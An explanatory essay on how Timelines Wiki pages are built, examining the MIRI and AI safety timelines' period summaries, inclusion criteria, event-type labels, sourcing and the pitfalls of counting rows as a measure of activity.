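# How Timelines Wiki pages are built: period summaries, event tables, attention data and notes on coverage

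## What Timelines Wiki is, and the summary that opens a page

Timelines Wiki is a website where each page presents the history of one subject, such as an organisation, a company or a field of research, as a table of dated events, most of them with footnotes. Issa Rice began the site in 2017, and Rice's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) dates from June 30 of that year. Vipul Naik, who later expanded some of the pages, reviews the work of other contributors, including Sebastian Sanchez and an editor called Hith.

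Timelines Wiki covers a wide range of subjects. Sanchez answered a reviewer's comments on *Talk:Timeline of Our World in Data*, the discussion page for a timeline of a statistics website, and Naik reviewed a timeline of wikis on *Talk:Timeline of wikis*. A task list on the wiki includes the start-up investor Y Combinator. One cluster of pages covers AI safety, the field that tries to reduce risks from artificial intelligence, and effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

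At least some of the writing is contract work. In *Portfolio of Issa Rice*, Rice directs readers to a contract work profile on Naik's website, and the wiki's task list links to Sanchez's entry on the same site. Naik therefore seems to commission pages as well as write and review them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in January 2013. Its timeline is one of the fullest on the wiki for an AI safety organisation.

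### The parts of a page

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, as it stood around September 2024, has nearly every part of the usual layout. It opens with a coverage notice, which gives the date up to which the editors have researched the subject closely (November 2021, although the rows run on to June 2024). Sample questions follow, to give readers who arrive without a purpose something to look up. The big picture then divides the history into periods and summarises each. The full timeline comes next, as a table with one row for each event and columns for the year, the month and date, the event type and the details. Readers can sort the rows by event type, a short label such as Publication, Financial or Staff. Numerical and visual data, such as yearly mentions on Google Scholar, give a rough idea of how much attention the subject has had. The page closes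 with meta information, where the editors record who built it, what it still lacks and where to look for updates.

Other pages leave out some of these parts or handle them differently. *Timeline of AI safety* has no sample questions but adds a table of highlights by year. *Timeline of OpenAI* has both, and its full timeline gives the whole date in the year column and replaces the month and date column with a caption. *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*, on a nonprofit that campaigns about the risks of powerful technologies, has no meta information. Two much thinner pages are *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, on a research centre at Berkeley, and *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, on a group that studies how to prevent suffering on a vast scale in the future.

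| Subject of the page | Periods in the big picture | Summary by year | Sample questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 8 | none | 5 |
| AI safety | 5 | 2013–2023 | none |
| OpenAI | 4 | 2015–2025 | 11 |
| Future of Life Institute | 2 | none | 4 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 1 | none | none |
| Foundational Research Institute | 0 | none | none |

The summary on the Center for Human-Compatible AI page has a single period, 2016 to the present, in which the centre "is established and begins producing research". The summary on the Foundational Research Institute page has column headings but no rows. But both pages have event tables, with 11 and 19 rows respectively, and both tables end in the first months of 2018. Rice, who wrote the first version of each page, seems to have collected events first and left the summary for later. This order is sensible because a writer has to know roughly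 what happened before dividing a history into periods. So a missing summary doesn't mean the events below it are poor. The 11 events on the first page cover less than two years and may not have periods worth naming.

### Periods and years

The big picture table has three columns: the time period, a "development summary" of a few words, and "more details", which can be a long paragraph. A May 2026 copy of the AI safety page divides the subject into five periods.

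The period up to 1950 is labelled "Fictional portrayals only" and covers stories about robots that escape human control. From 1950 to 2000, scientific speculation joins the fiction, with commentary from the mathematician I. J. Good, the writer Vernor Vinge and the computer scientist Bill Joy. The years from 2000 to 2012 bring the first organisations, including MIRI, and close ties to transhumanism, a movement whose members hope to use technology to overcome human biological limits. From 2013 to 2022, AI safety becomes mainstream and separates from transhumanism. During this period, the philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, OpenAI is founded, and the foundation Open Philanthropy becomes a key funder. The last period begins in late 2022, when OpenAI releases ChatGPT. Companies race one another, campaigners call for a pause in AI development, and the British and American governments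 set up AI safety institutes.

The editors chose the four breaks on different grounds. The 1950 break depends on who was writing about the subject, and the 2000 break on the founding of organisations. The 2013 break fits changes at a single organisation, MIRI, which had just sold its Singularity Summit conferences and was changing its name. The late 2022 break is based on a commercial product from a company whose main business was building AI. These choices are reasonable, but someone writing a history of the field's funding would probably want a break that the five-period table lacks, around 2016, when Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area and began to give on a much larger scale.

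The labels are also less precise than the rows beneath them. "Fictional portrayals only" cannot be right for the years before 1950, because the full timeline has two events of the type Publication in that period. One is Samuel Butler's *Darwin among the Machines* (1863), on the possibility that machines would supplant humans, and the other is a 1948 work in which John von Neumann discussed automata that could construct "higher entities". The details column has the more careful wording that *most* discussion took the form of fiction. Readers who skim only the labels will miss both corrections.

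A second table on the AI safety page gives highlights for each year from 2013 to 2023, including events too short-lived for the period summaries. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund that drew on the fortune of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, announced its launch in February 2022 with a plan to distribute at least $100 million that year. In November FTX collapsed and the fund's whole team resigned, leaving AI safety projects without money they had counted on. The entry for 2022 covers both the fund's arrival and the collapse, while the summary of 2013 to 2022 omits them and lists Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk as the key funders. The entry for 2017 likewise links a rise in cryptocurrency prices to a run of donations to MIRI, an explanation too specific for a ten-year summary.

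The yearly table needs more upkeep, however, and can fall behind the listed events. The May 2026 copy has events up to May 2025 but no highlights for 2024 or 2025. On the OpenAI page, in a copy from June 2026, the yearly summary runs from the company's founding in 2015 to 2025.

### Sample questions

On the MIRI page, the editors call the sample questions experimental and compare them to the reading questions in some books. Three of the five questions come with instructions for finding the answer. For instance, to learn how MIRI's mission has changed, the reader sorts the table by event type and looks at the rows labeled "Mission".

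The sort works well here, bringing together four statements that MIRI made on its tax returns. In 2000 the aim was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By 2007 it was to develop safe artificial general intelligence and to foster a community of researchers. The 2010 version added the wider purpose of making humanity more likely to survive future technology. In the 2013 version, the opening words replaced the aim of building such a system with that of ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact". These four rows are enough to show that MIRI went from setting out to build a superhuman machine to worrying about other people building one. The rows stop at 2015, so the sort doesn't cover the decade since.

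Another question is which Singularity Summits MIRI hosted and when. Sorting for "Conference" turns up all seven, from Stanford in May 2006 to the last in October 2012, along with conferences hosted by others. It misses Singularity University's December 2012 announcement that it had acquired the Summit, because that row has no event type. The remaining question is what MIRI did in its first ten years, for which the page directs readers to scan the rows for 2000 to 2009.

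Two other questions are more unusual, because the editors describe them as difficult or impossible to answer from the current version. One is when certain big donations took place, "for instance, the one by Peter Thiel", the technology investor. That warning is out of date, since somebody has added the answers to the table without updating the question. The table now has a row for the fundraiser of December 2005 to February 2006 in which Thiel matched gifts up to $100,000, one for a $500,000 donation from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb in 2014, and one for two very large cryptocurrency gifts in 2021.

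The other question is whether MIRI had "done more things" in 2010–2013 or in 2014–2017. Comparing the number of rows will not settle this, because the number for a year depends on what the editors looked for and found as well as on what MIRI did. This is the best question in the set for a historian, because the most tempting misuse of the table is to treat row counts as a measure of activity.

On other pages the questions have a more modest purpose. Most of the eleven on the OpenAI page match one event type each, so together they serve as an index to the table. The four on the Future of Life Institute page have no sorting instructions, and one of them, on how the institute has contributed to policy recommendations, can't be answered by sorting alone because it requires judgement.

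### Eight overlapping periods

On the AI safety page, each period begins where the last one ends. The summary on the MIRI page has the same three columns but is a different kind of table.

| Time period | Development summary, shortened |
|---|---|
| 1998–2002 | Publications on creating a superhuman AI |
| 2004–2009 | Tyler Emerson is executive director |
| 2006–2009 | The modern rationalist community forms |
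| 2006–2012 | The Singularity Summits take place |
| 2009–2012 | Michael Vassar is president |
| 2011–2015 | Luke Muehlhauser is executive director |
| 2013–present | Change of focus, from outreach to research |
| 2015–present | Nate Soares is executive director |

The year 2009 falls into four of these periods and 2003 into none, although in 2003 MIRI cancelled its programming-language project and Yudkowsky wrote to a mailing list about the need for an executive director. These problems arise because one column mixes terms of office, a series of conferences, a shift in strategy, and the growth of the rationalist community, which gathered around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason well and was never the same thing as MIRI.

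Naik raised this on December 8, 2024, in a review on Timelines Wiki's *Talk:Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2024). He wrote that he did not mind a little overlap, but there was now so much that it "gets in the way of good understanding". Hith had kept editing after Naik's previous review on September 30, so the table Naik criticised may have been longer than the one above, but the one above already had the main overlaps.

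He proposed two tables. One would have a row for each leader, from Emerson to Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive in 2023, describing the situation they inherited, what they did that was new and what they left behind. The other would list changes that did not coincide with any leader's term, such as the rise of the rationalist community and the move away from the Singularity theme.

This would help, though it would not remove every overlap. Vassar was still president when Muehlhauser became executive director in November 2011, so two leaders served at once, and the rationalist community formed in the middle of the Summit years. The larger gain would be fairer treatment of the leaders. At present Muehlhauser's row contains praise for turning the organisation around, while the details cell in Vassar's row is empty. The footnotes to that praise cite a post by Muehlhauser's successor, a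 comment by Muehlhauser himself and a comment by another user of the forum LessWrong. If editors had to describe what each leader inherited and what they left, they would have to find evidence for Vassar too, and better evidence for Muehlhauser.

A table of leaders has its own bias, since it encourages readers to explain events by who was in charge. Naik's second table partly corrects this. So would the summary by year that he suggested in September and again in December, like the one on the AI safety page. It would describe 2017 as the year of new money and 2018 as the year MIRI decided to keep most of its research private by default.

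Naik's other worry is harder to deal with. He had the impression, which he said might be mistaken, that MIRI's "clout and significance" in the AI safety conversation had declined, and he thought the page did not convey this. He asked how its structure could show the decline or, if he was wrong, persuade him otherwise. One idea was a table of how a writer who uses the name Larks had placed MIRI in a yearly review of AI safety charities, which ended in 2021.

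Nearly every row on the page is about MIRI or its people, so a reader can see whether MIRI was busy but can't compare it with the rest of its field. An organisation can publish more each year and still become less important if its field grows faster.

Comparing it with the AI safety page helps a little. That page's summary of 2000 to 2012 opens with MIRI's founding, and its summary of 2013 to 2022 opens with MIRI's change of name. The summary of the period since late 2022 mentions OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, the Future of Life Institute and two governments, but not MIRI. That looks like the decline Naik had in mind. But he helped to write the page, so it is weak independent support for his impression, and other parts of it count against a decline. The yearly highlights omit MIRI in 2022 and 2023, but they also omit it in every year from 2013 to 2016, when, according to the page,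 it was growing. MIRI's people are also prominent in the recent rows, which include Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, his TED talk the same year, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he and Soares published in September 2025. MIRI may have lost its place at the centre of the research field while its founder gained a much larger public audience. A table meant to show a decline in "influence" would have to choose between influence on researchers and influence on the public.

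### Chronicle and narrative

Hayden White's essay "The Value of Narrativity in the Representation of Reality" (1980) distinguishes three ways of recording the past. Annals list years, with events beside some of them. In White's example, the medieval Annals of Saint Gall, many years are left blank without explanation. A chronicle follows a central subject in chronological order but breaks off without a conclusion. A narrative history gives events meaning by arranging them into a story with a beginning, a middle and an end.

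By this test a full timeline is a chronicle. It has a central subject, and it stops where the editors stopped. The May 2026 copy of the AI safety page, for example, ends without a conclusion. Its last row is an interview from May 2025 in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared AI to a train that nobody can stop but that somebody might steer. Unlike White's annalist, the editors are bothered by empty years. A July 2017 note on the MIRI page lists the years with few events so far, as places to look for more.

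An advantage of the strict order over prose is that readers always know which of two events came first. Where the rows carry enough context, they can also start anywhere and read in either direction. The drawback is that most timelines do not introduce their subject. The MIRI page has a row for the first email on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and related matters, and SL4 then appears repeatedly in the rows for the early years. Naik asked the editors to explain why the list had mattered so much to MIRI, which a prose history would typically do in its opening pages.

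The big picture presents events as a story, such as the "Mainstreaming of AI safety" or a director turning a struggling organisation around. It also includes causal claims, which have less support than the dates. In the table of periods on the AI safety page, ChatGPT "triggers" an arms race between companies, but in the yearly table just below, it is only "a likely trigger". Neither statement has a footnote, while almost every event in the full timeline has at least one, so the most interpretive parts of the page are the hardest for a reader to check.

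Leaving the causes out is no better, as Naik's December review shows. The MIRI page has rows for the new leadership of April 2023 and for the strategy of May 2024, under which MIRI would try to persuade the major powers to halt frontier AI development. Another row covers the departure that June of its Agent Foundations researchers, who had worked on the mathematical theory of AI systems. These rows show that MIRI changed course, but Naik complained that they do not make clear why. He wanted the rise of ChatGPT and similar systems added to the big picture or to the rows on the change of focus. He offered this as his own reading of the history, so an editor who followed the advice would still need a source for it, ideally someone at MIRI explaining the decision at the time.

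## Which events get a row, and what counting them can show

The history of almost any subject has more events than a table can hold, so editors have to decide which ones get a row. Some pages state their inclusion criteria above the full timeline. On others, including the MIRI page, readers have to infer the criteria from the rows.

*Inclusion criteria for full timeline in timelines*, a Timelines Wiki guideline page for contributors, gives several overlapping reasons for having inclusion rules. One is that readers can tell from the rules what a page is about. A page with a row for the launch of every organisation in a field, but none for what the organisations did next, is a history of new entrants. If a page has rows only for organisations above a certain size, its editors think the large organisations are the ones worth following.

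Written rules also help prevent clutter. Staff changes, grants and blog posts are easy to collect in bulk, and enough of them will make other events hard to find. How many is too many depends on the subject. If a foundation rarely gives money away, each grant shows something about its thinking, but if it makes hundreds of grants, a row for each would make the table hard to use. They also keep a page consistent when a new editor takes over.

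The editors suggest considering stopping work on a page at 300 rows. They treat 500 as a soft limit, beyond which they prefer to split the page in two. They base these numbers on how much a person can take in and on what browsers and the wiki's software can comfortably handle.

### The rules on particular pages

The simplest rule for including an event is a threshold, such as the $50 million minimum for a single grant on Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation* in August 2022. Of the page's 69 rows, 37 have the event type Grant, and they run from $50 million for the World Health Organization to $1.55 billion for Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poor countries. A threshold is easy to apply and check, but it excludes small grants that opened up new lines of research, which tilts the page towards expensive work such as buying vaccines. Sorting the table for grants also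 misses a $51 million grant to the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa and one of up to $220 million to Aeras, a developer of tuberculosis vaccines, because neither row has an event type.

Another solution is to move the data to a separate table. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Bitcoin* includes every update of Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the currency. These updates used to be rows in the full timeline, but the editors moved them to their own table, where each entry needs fewer words and does not interrupt the rest of the history.

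The AI safety page on Timelines Wiki has three stated rules, which the editors describe as a partial list:

- They have tried to include the launch of every AI safety organisation, with an approximate date where they could not find an exact one.
- They include most of Open Philanthropy's grants in AI safety, though they may have left out small ones and not yet added recent ones.
- They have tried to be comprehensive about important fiction and speculation from before 2000. From 2000 onwards they are more selective, and look for commentary that was relatively notable or changed the conversation in some community.

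The page mostly follows the first rule, but it has no launch row for METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, even though two rows mention it. The warning about recent grants matters because a reader who sorts the table by event type could easily conclude that the collapse of FTX in November 2022 ended the funding of AI safety. In the May 2026 copy, the last row for an Open Philanthropy grant is from March 2022, and the last row of any kind labelled Funding is from the month of the collapse.

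The MIRI page has no stated rules for which events get a row. Naik asked for some in his Timelines Wiki review of September 2024 and again that December, suggesting that the editors base them on their existing practice. This would take some work, because the existing rows include the departure of an executive assistant in 2013 and a $32,000 grant to AI Impacts, a small forecasting project connected to MIRI. A rule written for major events would probably exclude both.

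### What an organisation would leave out

A timeline by outsiders should include events that its subject would leave out of its own. In the May 2025 entry of *Our story*, the Gates Foundation cites 25 years of progress in the heading and announces that it will spend $200 billion over the next 20 years. The wiki's much older page has a row for an $87 million grant to a student data project that had failed by April 2014. Another row covers a seven-year teaching programme in Florida, about which *Nonprofit Quarterly* found little evidence that students had done any better.

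Most of the differences are less dramatic. According to Timelines Wiki's guidelines, the editors care more than an organisation does about when things first happened, such as the start of a blog or mailing list, or the first mention of an idea that later became important. The page on GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, has rows for early blog posts in which its staff were still working out what they thought. The editors also draw more on blogs and mailing lists, and cover more about competitors and other related organisations.

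Registering a domain name is a typical event of this kind. Timelines Wiki's *Domain names in timelines* argues for including it because anyone can look up a registration, a web address is part of an organisation's public identity, and addresses often change hands when an organisation changes its name. If no archived copy of an early website exists, the registration may be some of the earliest evidence of the site. The only concern the editors state is that these entries could clutter a timeline.

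The MIRI page on Timelines Wiki has ten of these rows, nine of them from between 2011 and 2013. In June 2011 singularity.org was an empty placeholder. By July it redirected to a page on MIRI's site, and in June 2012 MIRI made it its main address. In February 2013 MIRI's new site appeared at intelligence.org, and by that August Singularity University was running singularity.org. So MIRI moved to a Singularity address only about six months before it gave up the Singularity Summit. This suggests, more clearly than any other row on the page, that MIRI had not been planning to drop the name for long.

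But nine rows are a fifth of everything listed for those three years, and one or two could convey the same information. Most of them also rely on the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they give a range of dates within which somebody observed a redirect, and often lack the date of the change itself. A small table of addresses, like the one for Bitcoin's software versions, would probably suit this information better.

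Two databases hold much of what the editors leave out. The Donations List Website records donations and documents about donors and recipients, and Org Watch records who has worked at which organisation. Both are meant to be as complete as their data and labour allow. A timeline should include only donations that were large enough to affect an organisation or significant for some other reason, and only the more important staff changes.

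The databases also attach a document to every organisation it concerns, however slightly. For example, the staff of a group that evaluates animal charities explained their own donations in a blog post, which the Donations List Website lists under MIRI because one of them mentioned MIRI in a single sentence. Org Watch lists a comment by someone who had applied for jobs at several organisations, including MIRI. Neither document belongs on the MIRI timeline. Conversely, a blog's first post or a project's launch makes a good row but may not count as a donation, a document or a change of staff. A historian who wants to know how much money MIRI received, or how many people worked there, should therefore start with the databases and use the timeline to learn about other events.

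### Preludes, backdrops and surprises

Strict inclusion criteria can make a table dull and hide causes. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline coherence and editorial vision* recommends including some rows that stretch the criteria if readers learn enough from them to make up for the confusion.

Their example is the page on Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the rail system around San Francisco. One of its early rows is about Emperor Norton, a nineteenth-century San Franciscan who had declared himself emperor of the United States. He issued a proclamation describing something like the Transbay Tube, the tunnel BART trains now use to cross under the bay. Norton had nothing to do with BART, but the row shows how old the idea was.

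Norton's row is a prelude row, which covers something that happened before the page's subject existed. Editors have the most freedom with these rows because almost nothing in a prelude is compulsory. They might include early and inaccurate visions of the subject, feasibility studies, rival projects, or events in a founder's life. Most people read from the top, so these rows also introduce ideas that readers will carry through the rest of the table. The editors advise returning to the prelude throughout the work, since it is hard to know at the start which early events will matter. On the Bitcoin page, these rows have the event type Prelude, so readers can group them.

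The guideline page mentions MIRI as a case where a founder's early life is worth including, with a warning against hagiography. The MIRI page has ten rows before the founding in July 2000, and nearly all of them are about Yudkowsky, from his birth in 1979 to the essays and mailing lists of his late teens and early twenties. His co-founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, first appear on the day of the founding. The page also has no row for Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the coming technological singularity, the idea in MIRI's original name, although the AI safety page has one. These early rows could give readers the impression that the whole project came from Yudkowsky alone.

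Once the subject exists, the editors also want some backdrop events. They describe a page as having two timelines, one of the subject and one of its surroundings. The surroundings can change for years without any obvious effect and then cross a threshold. For instance, a city's population grows, and much later its trains are full. The whole backdrop is far too large to write out, but if it appears only when it affects the subject, the change seems sudden and unexplained. The release of ChatGPT, which Naik wanted added to the MIRI page, would be a backdrop event.

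The MIRI page has at least one good surprise, a June 2010 row about *Zendegi*, a Greg Egan novel with a "Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project" modelled on MIRI's work. MIRI was evidently well known enough by then for an established science fiction writer to invent a version of it. The row lists only the resemblances, and would be better if it also included how Egan treated the project. Another unexpected but less informative row is for July 14, 2017, when the timeline itself began to circulate.

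### Why the rows are not a fair sample

Besides this deliberate selection, timelines have unintended selection, which is the greater danger for anyone counting events. Timelines Wiki's *Representativeness of events in timelines* warns that, unless a page says otherwise, readers should not assume its events are a representative sample of everything relevant that happened.

Events that are easy to find and have a definite date are over-represented because of how editors build these pages. An editor reads a source, adds the events that have dates, follows its references, runs some searches and repeats the process. A public launch will get a row, but a disagreement that built up in private over two years probably won't. Editors use rough checks, such as asking experts what is missing or combining existing lists, but they have no formal test.

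The exception is a page that lists everything. Rice's page on the publications of Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about risks from AI, was meant to include every nontrivial piece he had published by the time the page was first written. A reader can use it to find out whether Shulman published more in 2006–2010 or in 2011–2015, or more on LessWrong than on his own blog. Counting by month makes little sense even here, because Shulman might finish a piece in one month and post it in another, so the count may show only his posting habits. The page also becomes less complete as he publishes more.

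Comparing two pages is harder still. Rice created the page on American libertarianism and Sanchez the one on environmentalism, and they may have had different ideas of what deserved a row. The guideline page gives an example of the problem. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, had published only a handful of reports and articles, so its timeline included all the major ones. The Ludwig von Mises Institute, which promotes libertarian economics, had published hundreds of books and thousands of articles with no clear sign of which were important, so the editors left out its publications in the first round of work. Counting rows would therefore make the Niskanen Center look more productive than the Mises Institute.

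This is a strong argument against comparing totals, but the editors do not think it makes the pages useless. They expect someone with a timeline to judge better than someone relying on memory, which favours whatever comes to mind most easily.

### Recounting MIRI's years

Readers can check the warning against the MIRI page. Its note on the emptier years, dated July 6, 2017, gives counts of one event each for 2003 and 2007, and three each for 2008, 2010 and 2017. In the September 2024 copy on Timelines Wiki, 2003 has three rows, 2007 has seven and 2008 has six. The counts for these past years rose because someone had read more about them.

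The footnotes show roughly how this happened. Three of the seven rows for 2007 and two of the six for 2008 cite the same LessWrong post, Brandon Reinhart's examination of MIRI's finances and activities. A fourth row for 2007 comes from a tax return that Rice opened on July 8, two days after the note. The 2003 row on the cancellation of the Flare programming language cites a wiki page that he opened on July 13. Without Reinhart's post, the table would show much less activity for 2007, even though MIRI would have done the same things that year.

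The effect is larger for workshops. Between November 2012 and April 2017 the page has 25 rows for research workshops, ten of them in 2016. All 25 cite a single page on MIRI's website, and most say only that a workshop took place. In 2018 MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, ran eight workshops for computer scientists, but these share one row, which says that seven more followed the first. The 2016 workshops have more rows than the 2018 ones because an editor copied one list line by line and summarised the other.

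The answer to the sample question of whether MIRI did more in 2010–2013 or in 2014–2017 therefore depends on which types of row a reader thinks should count. The table below assigns rows that span two years to the earlier year, and each line keeps the exclusions of the line above.

| Rows counted | 2010–2013 | 2014–2017 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All rows | 52 | 55 |
| Without research workshops | 46 | 36 |
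| Also without domain names | 37 | 36 |
| Also without social media accounts | 32 | 36 |

The later period is slightly ahead, then well behind, then level, then ahead again. Each of these exclusions is defensible. The workshops took real effort, but their 19 separate rows dominate the later period's total, and opening a Twitter account is hardly comparable to writing a research paper. Since the ranking depends on such choices, the totals can't show which period was more active.

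Some smaller counts are more reliable. If MIRI's list of workshops was complete, the increase from six research workshops in the earlier period to 19 in the later one is real, and it fits the organisation's move from outreach to research. But Rice consulted the list on July 1, 2017, so the later count would leave out any workshop held after that.

The Gates Foundation page is an even clearer example. Rice looked for every grant of at least $50 million, but for other events he relied on op-eds, news searches and the foundation's press releases. He had read the press releases only up to September 2012. From 2011–2013 to 2014–2016, the rows labelled Grant rise from 14 to 22, while all other rows fall from 26 to four. The foundation surely kept doing things other than making large grants, so the fall probably reflects Rice's sources. The page has only one row after April 2017, when Rice was building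 it, for the Gateses' divorce announcement in 2021.

### The AI safety page near its limit

The May 2026 copy of the AI safety page on Timelines Wiki has about 296 rows, almost exactly the number at which the editors suggest thinking about stopping. There is room for another 200 before the soft ceiling, or about seven more years of history at the rate of 2022 and 2023, which have 28 rows each. To make room sooner, the editors could start with the 60 or so rows labelled Funding. Nearly half of these cite one list of Open Philanthropy's donations, so they would fit easily into a separate table.

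The AI safety page also covers some years thinly or not at all. It has only five rows for 2024, none of them after May, although that was an eventful year for AI safety. A row for February 2025 compares the Paris summit on AI with the one held in Seoul in 2024, which has no row of its own. No row begins in 2007 or 2012, although the MIRI page has 11 rows for 2012. One of those is for a long critique of MIRI by Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, who later ran Open Philanthropy. The critique seems to meet the AI safety page's own test for including commentary, which is that it mattered to a particular community.

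In December 2017 Evan Sandhoefner tweeted a screenshot of the page's rows up to 2002, which then made up a fifth of the timeline, to show that progress on AI safety was accelerating. He may well have been right. The editors had tried to be comprehensive before 2000 and were more selective afterwards, which should have made the growth look smaller than it was. But recent blog posts and grants are also much easier to find and date than a lecture from the 1970s, which would make the growth look larger. Nobody can tell from the screenshot which effect was stronger.

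## How a row is written and sourced

An editor adding an event fills in four cells. In the September 2024 version of Timelines Wiki's MIRI page, these are the year, the month and date, the event type and the details, with footnotes after the claims they support.

A date cell need not hold one exact date. A fundraiser that ran over the new year has 2005–2006 in the year column and both full dates beside it. Some rows have "approximate" or "early" next to the date, and the row for the 2003 cancellation of MIRI's programming language has no month. The row for the programmer Edward Kmett has three dates, because he joined MIRI in August 2018, MIRI announced it in November and he answered questions on Reddit in December.

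### Sorting by event type

Sorting by event type helps a reader follow one topic, such as MIRI's changing aims in the Mission rows of 2000, 2007, 2010 and 2013. The editors also noted in these rows how long each mission statement stayed in use, so the four rows together cover every year from 2000 to 2015.

However, the Mission rows only track the wording on MIRI's tax returns. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) described its original goal as reaching smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. That was arguably the biggest change in MIRI's history, but it falls in the middle of the period covered by the first Mission row, because the tax returns used the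 same wording from 2000 to 2006. The page has a row for Yudkowsky's change of mind, but its event type is blank, so sorting the table won't group it with the Mission rows.

Twenty-seven rows have no event type. They include Yudkowsky's birth, the sale of the Singularity Summit, MIRI's change of name, Peter Thiel joining its board of advisers, and four rows about MIRI's actual or possible office moves. Sorting by event type puts all of these in one unlabelled group, so a reader tracing MIRI's moves would have to read through the whole group.

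Inconsistent labels can mislead more than blank ones, because the reader gets a list that looks complete. The rows in which Emerson, Vassar, Muehlhauser and Soares take charge of MIRI all have the type Staff. Bourgon's appointment as chief executive has the type Leadership, which no other row has, so a reader who looks only at the Staff rows could easily conclude that Soares never stepped down. The communications strategy of May 2024 has the type Publication, so it is missing from the Strategy rows. A short fixed list of types would prevent most of these inconsistencies.

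### What goes in the details

*Detail construction for full timeline in timelines*, another Timelines Wiki guideline page, gives the rules for the last column. Editors write in the present tense and use "would" for anything that happened later. In the row for April 2010, for example, MIRI promotes Amy Willey Labenz to chief operating officer, and she "would also serve" as executive producer of the Summits. This helps readers separate what people knew at the time from what came afterwards.

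Editors mainly aim to write rows that readers can understand without opening the sources, reading other rows or following links to Wikipedia, so a row needs context as well as a statement of what happened. In a timeline of scientific discoveries, for instance, the editors want some account of what the discoverer already knew and was trying to do. If the discovery follows from an earlier one, the row should briefly explain how the two are connected and how they differ, and perhaps why so much or so little time passed between them.

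A row should also explain why the event mattered, even if this only became clear years later, and what became of it. If a government adopts a measure, the same row might cover its ratification or repeal, especially if these don't have rows of their own. People need a few words of introduction, such as "famous science fiction author Isaac Asimov". If the person was still unknown at the time, the editors suggest saying that the person later became famous and whether this work helped.

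Readers can re-sort the table, so a row's text must not depend on its position. An editor can mention another event by name but should not refer to "the row above". The MIRI page has a subtler case of this problem in its Staff row for September 2009, where Labenz starts an internship during which she would uncover "the embezzlement". Two other rows, both of type Financial, contain the details: MIRI lost $118,803 to theft by two former employees. A reader who sorts by type and reads only the Staff rows will see the embezzlement mentioned without any explanation.

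The rows in Timelines Wiki are also meant to form a story in date order. Repeating the background in each row makes it easy to understand on its own, but makes the table tedious to read in sequence. The repetition seems worthwhile for a historian, because tables are better than prose for looking things up.

The last rule is about balance, because an organisation's own website is a convenient source but often a one-sided one. The editors give the example of GiveWell, which has a page of quotations about itself. One is from *Half the Sky*, a book that suggested donors consider using GiveWell to decide where to give. The quotation is accurate, but the editors learned from reviews that the book also suggested Charity Navigator, a rival that GiveWell had criticised. A row that names both better shows how people saw GiveWell at the time, as one of two places to look for advice. The editors recommend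 reading the text around any such quotation in the original source, although in this case they relied on the reviews.

### Evidence and further reading

According to Timelines Wiki, references let readers check each concrete fact in a row and give them somewhere to read more. The editors expect the facts in every row to be checkable. They admit that this is harder for sentences about what "would" happen, because they can rarely find one article to cite for a slow decline or a lasting influence. For further reading, they like reactions from the time, including threads on Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News, even if nothing in them deserves a mention in the row.

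Timelines Wiki recommends always citing the primary source. A row about a newspaper article, for example, should have a footnote that links to the article. Wikipedia's editors are more cautious. They accept primary sources for plain statements of fact, but want articles to rely mainly on secondary sources and do not let contributors add their own interpretations of primary ones.

The early years of the MIRI page would be much emptier under Wikipedia's approach. Few outsiders wrote about MIRI then, and most of the footnotes for 2000 to 2004 cite MIRI's news pages, its tax returns, Yudkowsky's website and posts on the SL4 mailing list. These sources make the record fuller, but for those years readers mostly see MIRI as it described itself.

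For books, the editors ask for page numbers, which they put after the footnote marker so that one footnote can serve several rows. On the MIRI page, the first Mission row has a page number in this position, for page 3 of the tax return for 2000, but the other three Mission rows do not. A page number would help most in the row for December 2009, on the third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. According to the row, this was the first edition to mention Friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky. The row has no footnote, so a reader would have to search two editions of a very long book to confirm this.

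### The sale of the Singularity Summit

In the row for December 6, 2012, one cell covers an event, a reaction to it and what happened later. It begins with Singularity University's announcement that it had acquired the Singularity Summit from MIRI. It then reports that Joshua Fox approved of the sale because he thought the conference had always been off-topic for MIRI. It adds that Singularity University did not continue the Summit's original tradition, and that EA Global, a later conference for effective altruists, inherited some of its character. The cell also mentions that Labenz left MIRI around this time and later organised EA Global in some years.

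Each of these claims has its own footnote, and the footnotes differ in strength. The first cites the buyer's press release (Singularity University, 2012), which is dated December 6, as in the row, although the footnote gives December 9. Fox's comment comes from a LessWrong post written two months later. The two claims about the outcome rest on posts from May and June 2017 that Alyssa Vance wrote or co-wrote, so they are closer to one informed person's opinion than to established fact. The claim about Labenz's departure rests on a private message she sent in 2022, which readers cannot consult.

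The row describes the sale well but still doesn't give a reason for it. The press release, which the editor had already cited, mentions that MIRI was becoming more focused on research. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the executive director calls this the biggest shift in operations since the Summit began in 2006. He thought MIRI had done enough movement-building after 12 years spent largely on it. One sentence from either source would have explained the sale.

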